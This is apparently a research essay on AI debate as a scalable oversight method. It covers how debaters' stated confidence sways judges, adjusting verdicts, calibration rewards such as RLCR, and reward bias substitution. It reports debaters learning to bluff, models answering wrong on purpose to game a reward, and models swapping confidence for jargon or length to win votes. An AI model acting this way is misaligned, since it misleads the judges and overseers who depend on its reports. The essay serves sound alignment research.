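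Before training, the right debater sounded confident in 80% of debates and the wrong one in 50%. Suppose training raises these figures to 96% and 95%. Exactly one side then sounds confident in about 9% of debates, down from 50%, and that side is right 56% of the time, down from 80%. The warranted ratio falls from 4 to about 1.3, so an evaluator who keeps using 4 gives confidence far too much weight.

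Some evidence suggests that training pushes models toward overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct, which makes models trained on those scores overconfident. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also cites earlier findings that training on human feedback can worsen overconfidence. In *One Bias After Another*, all five reward models gave a direct wrong answer a higher score than the same answer with a hedge. A model trained on those scores would lose reward for hedging its wrong answers, which are the ones it should hedge.

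But the drift doesn't always happen. In one experiment from *Reward Bias Substitution*, a small Llama model's average stated confidence went only from 0.81 to 0.80 after 600 steps of training against a reward model. The run was short, and longer training might have had more effect.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters to win can also make the judge more accurate overall. The researchers first fine-tuned their GPT-4-Turbo judge on human judgments, partly because the original was too easy to persuade. It had agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. The improvement in accuracy could have come from the content of the debaters' arguments, so it doesn't show that their confidence remained evidence that they were right.

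### What full adjustment does to the incentive

If the evaluator removes the whole effect of confidence from the verdicts used in training, a debater gains nothing from either bluffing or honest hedging. When its evidence is weak, it gets the same reward for writing "I am not sure" as for writing "certainly". Any existing link between confidence and correctness might survive for a while, but the reward does nothing to maintain it.

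Even this neutrality depends on a good estimate of the judge's weight, w. If w is 0.5 and the evaluator subtracts 0.7 for each unit of confidence, each unit lowers the debater's log-odds by 0.2. The debater will then learn to hedge everything, including what it knows. If the evaluator subtracts only 0.3, the debater still benefits from bluffing.

An evaluator could train debaters on fully adjusted verdicts and add λd back when deciding which side is right. This keeps the evidence that confidence provides without rewarding bluffs, as long as the verdicts with λd added back never influence training, including the choice of which version of a debater to keep.

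### Paying debaters for accurate confidence

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning one on which an arguer does best on average by stating its true credence. Subtracting it from 1 turns it into a reward:

reward = 1 − (c − T)²,

where c is the stated probability and T is correctness (1 or 0). A debater with credence 0.6 that states 0.6 earns 0.84 when it is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, so it expects 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and expects only 0.60.

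For any credence K, the expected reward is

1 − K(1 − K) − (c − K)².

The debater controls only the last term, so exaggerating by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.01 and exaggerating by 0.4 adds a penalty of 0.16. If the debater is also rewarded for winning, that reward can outweigh the penalty for a slight exaggeration.

Suppose that moving stated confidence from 0 to 1 raises a debater's chance of winning by v, at an even rate, and the evaluator multiplies the Brier reward by s. The debater then chooses c to make vc − s(c − K)² as large as possible, which gives

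c = K + v/(2s).

If v is 0.4 and s is 1, the debater exaggerates by 0.2. It reports credences of 0.5 and 0.6 as 0.7 and 0.8, which the judge can still tell apart, but it reports credences of 0.8 and 0.95 both as 1. Doubling s halves the exaggeration. Fully adjusting the training verdict removes it, because v is then zero. Full adjustment therefore works well with proper scoring, which gives the debater a reason to be honest once bluffing no longer helps.

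A debater that thinks its assigned answer has a 10% chance of being right would have to say so to earn the best score, and that would concede the debate. The evaluator could instead ask the debater privately how likely its answer is to be right. Prasad and Nguyen kept their debaters' bets on winning private in all but one version of their experiment.

### What calibration training has achieved

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns as little as a confident mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty:

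reward = T − (c − T)².

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It needs both the correctness reward and the Brier penalty. With only the Brier penalty, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance and zero for a deliberate error. Adding the correctness reward changes the expected total to p − p(1 − p) = p², which is 0.36 for the honest attempt and still zero for the deliberate error. The model therefore does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely and stating its real confidence.

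The balance between the two terms affects whether a model can gain by being wrong on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards allow this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative for any p below 0.5. A model whose best answer has a 40% chance of being right would then score better by answering wrongly on purpose. They report that some models learned to do this selectively on practical datasets when the reward allowed it.

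Tan and colleagues also describe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One such reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. At a credence of 0.6, overstating confidence by 0.2 reduces the average reward by 0.077 and understating it by 0.2 reduces the reward by 0.038, whereas the Brier penalty is 0.04 in both directions. Such a reward might suit debaters, because wanting to win pushes their confidence upwards.

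Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used questions that required combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from many examples so the model would often have to guess. They then tested it on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
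| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The AUROC columns matter most to a judge. After training on correctness alone, the model's confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although it had hardly helped before training either. After training with RLCR, AUROC reached 0.69. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert AUROC into a weight, a confidence gap of one standard deviation would raise the more confident debater's chance of being right from 50% to about 67%.

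Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to just 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip that analysis.

Confidence in incompatible answers to the same question should add up to no more than 100%. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, the model's total stayed close to 100% on the training task but still exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets. Two copies of the model defending different answers in a debate could therefore both state high confidence without either one bluffing.

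The order of training may matter too. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models whose stated confidence starts out concentrated on a few values explore too little during reinforcement learning. If a model nearly always says 95%, it rarely outputs 60%, so the reward has few chances to reinforce that answer. The paper also reports that first training the model on confidence targets calculated from its own sampled answers improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. A debater that has learned to write "certainly" every time could therefore be hard to correct by scoring alone. Another method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score but also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning.

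Zhu and colleagues come closest to applying such rewards to debate. When they rewarded their agents for correctness and calibrated confidence, some stopped engaging with the other agents' reasoning or confidence and gave only a final answer, so the researchers had to add a heuristic to make the agents respond to each other. A debater can be accurate and well calibrated without producing an argument that helps the judge.

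### Scoring needs answers

All of these rewards work only for questions whose answers somebody knows or will learn. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't check, so an evaluator could score only some debates, such as those about questions that experts later investigate or events settle.

Scoring a random tenth of debates makes the average Brier reward a tenth as large. In the earlier formula, the exaggeration becomes v/(2 × 0.1 × s), so s has to be ten times larger to have the same effect. If debaters choose their own answers, the correctness reward has to grow in the same proportion, or debaters may benefit from deliberate errors. The debaters also mustn't be able to tell which debates will be scored, or they could be honest in those and bluff in the rest.

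Scoring confidence against the judge's verdict would avoid the need for known correct answers, but a debater that can mislead the judge would then earn the best score by stating high confidence in a false claim.

Honesty learned on checkable questions may also transfer poorly to other questions. The model trained with RLCR had a calibration error seven times higher on the other datasets than on the training task, though still about half what it was before training.

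### How correcting one bias can shift another

Removing a feature from a reward doesn't remove the pressure to get a high reward. A debater that can no longer win by sounding sure may turn to jargon, length or dubious citations. *Reward Bias Substitution* studies this problem for corrections to reward models, and classifies the outcomes by comparing a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward:

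| Change in true quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

For a debate, true quality could be measured by the judge's accuracy against gold labels. The outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction. For example, a correction fitted to human verdicts might succeed where one fitted to a model judge's verdicts fails.

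In this account, overcorrection has two causes. One is overshoot, where the correction is in the right direction but too large, so making it smaller helps. The other is that the correction removes real evidence of quality contained in the feature, which rescaling generally can't recover.

The main experiment penalized length. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They repeated the training four times at each setting, then tested the resulting models on TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers to trivia questions, and on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

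| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. The researchers classify this as harmful substitution rather than overcorrection because the training pressure seems to have shifted from length to a second unwanted feature. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy near their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

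How it did so is less clear. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which adds words and already gets lower scores from reward models, but they didn't test this directly. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from the fall in accuracy and only 4 from the rise in confidence. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

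This experiment corrected for length, not confidence, and didn't involve debate, so it can't show how a confidence adjustment would affect debaters. It does show that correcting for something else can change how useful confidence is as evidence. Under the same assumptions as before, a fall in AUROC from 0.72 to 0.65 cuts the weight a judge should give to confidence by about a third. An evaluator who adds a length correction to a debate system should therefore re-estimate λ after training.

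### Why old debates can't settle the question

Evaluators usually test a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers or debates. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed only on such a set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every item.

The proof uses a simple case with three features. Call them confidence, jargon and quality, although the proof itself leaves them abstract. The original reward is their sum, and the correction removes confidence. In the audit set the three features are unrelated. In the starting model's own outputs, confidence has a correlation of r with jargon and q with quality, and each feature has a variance of 1. Let β be the strength of the pull that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour during training. Compared with training on the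 original reward, the correction then changes the averages by

jargon: −r/β, and quality: −q/β.

If this model tends to sound confident when its arguments are bad (q is negative), the correction improves quality. If it tends to sound confident when its arguments are good, the correction lowers quality. The audit set contains no information about r or q, because they describe a different set of outputs. The proof picks four starting models with different values and gets four different outcomes from the same correction:

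| Correlation with jargon (r) | Correlation with quality (q) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | Overcorrection |

The definition of substitution counts a shift in either direction, so it includes the third row, where jargon falls because it had been rising along with confidence. An evaluator should therefore check which way a feature has moved before concluding that debaters have found a new way to sway the judge.

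Audit sets still have some use despite the theorem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which ten reward models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well they worked in training. Audit debates drawn from the starting model would also reveal r and q, though they become less reliable as training moves the debater towards arguments it rarely made before.

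A second experiment in the paper shows how a fixed score can mislead. The researchers applied a published length correction to five reward models, then had each choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model choosing an answer compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The same could happen if an evaluator removed the overall correlation between confidence and winning without checking it within each debate.

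After training, the evaluator can measure what the audit set leaves out. A second theorem shows that the evaluator can identify the outcome from the change in true quality and the change in each other unwanted feature, both measured on the trained models' outputs. The guarantee covers only the features the evaluator tracks. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none included all the measurements needed to confirm success.

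### A test for over-adjustment after training

The appendix to *Reward Bias Substitution* proposes a way to separate the two origins of overcorrection. The evaluator trains a model with only a fraction of the correction applied, and repeats this for several fractions between 0 and 1. If some partial correction improves quality over no correction, the full correction was too large. If none does, the correction removed something informative that rescaling can't recover. The researchers recommend publishing the results for every fraction, but they didn't run this test on the corrections they evaluated.

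For a confidence adjustment, the evaluator would subtract a share g of the judge's estimated weight:

training log-odds = judge's log-odds − g × w × (C₁ − C₂).

On a fixed set of debates, the best share to subtract is 1 − λ/w, which is 0.37 in the running example. The test would therefore classify full adjustment as an overshoot, even though full adjustment fails because confidence contains evidence. So for confidence, the two origins overlap. The test shows whether a smaller subtraction would help, and it can help even when a cue is informative if the judge gives that cue too much weight. Every subtraction does harm only when λ is at least as large as w.

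Training can move the best share in either direction, so the evaluator has to find it by experiment:

1. Set aside questions with gold labels that play no part in training. Estimate w and λ on debates between untrained debaters.
2. Train debaters from the same starting model with g set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Keep everything else the same, including β, and train several times at each setting. Repeat the test with a second starting model, since the theorem shows that the outcome can depend on it.
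3. Hold new debates on the reserved questions. Record the judge's accuracy, each side's expressed confidence, and other features that could win votes, such as length, jargon, citations and false quotations.
4. Estimate w and λ again for each group of trained debaters.

A change in accuracy could come from the debaters' new behaviour or from the change in how the verdict is calculated. The evaluator can separate these by scoring every group's debates with every value of g. If debaters trained with g = 1 produce less accurate verdicts at every value, training has made their arguments less useful. If their verdicts are less accurate only under full adjustment, the debates still contain the evidence but the adjustment discards it.

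With each group's verdicts calculated under one common rule, the curve could take several shapes:

| As g rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy peaks partway | Full adjustment overshoots, and a smaller share works better |
| Accuracy falls from the start while other features stay the same | Any subtraction loses useful evidence |
| Accuracy falls while jargon, length or citations increase | Debaters have replaced confidence with another way to win |
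| Accuracy rises all the way to g = 1 | There is no sign of over-adjustment |

It wouldn't be surprising if adjusting verdicts worked best at moderate strength. *Wired for Overconfidence* instead adjusted the internal components that inflate a model's stated confidence, and that also worked best at moderate strength.

The evaluator can also check directly for over-adjustment by taking new debates where one side sounds more confident and comparing the average adjusted probability for that side with how often it is right. If the side is right more often than that average, the adjustment is discarding evidence. With 400 such debates, the margin of error on the side's accuracy is about 5 percentage points.

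Comparing the groups takes more data. With 1,000 debates per group and accuracy near 70%, the margin of error on a difference is about 4 points, which accounts only for variation between debates. Training runs also vary, as the wide interval in the length experiment shows, so five runs of 200 debates each are more informative than one run of 1,000. The more features the evaluator tracks, the more likely one is to appear to shift by chance.

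An evaluator can use the debaters' private credences to help explain a fall in λ. If those credences still distinguish right claims from wrong ones but the debaters' public wording doesn't, the debaters have learned to bluff, and scoring their confidence could help. If the credences have become uninformative too, adjusting for tone won't recover the lost evidence, and the evaluator should look for what went wrong in training.
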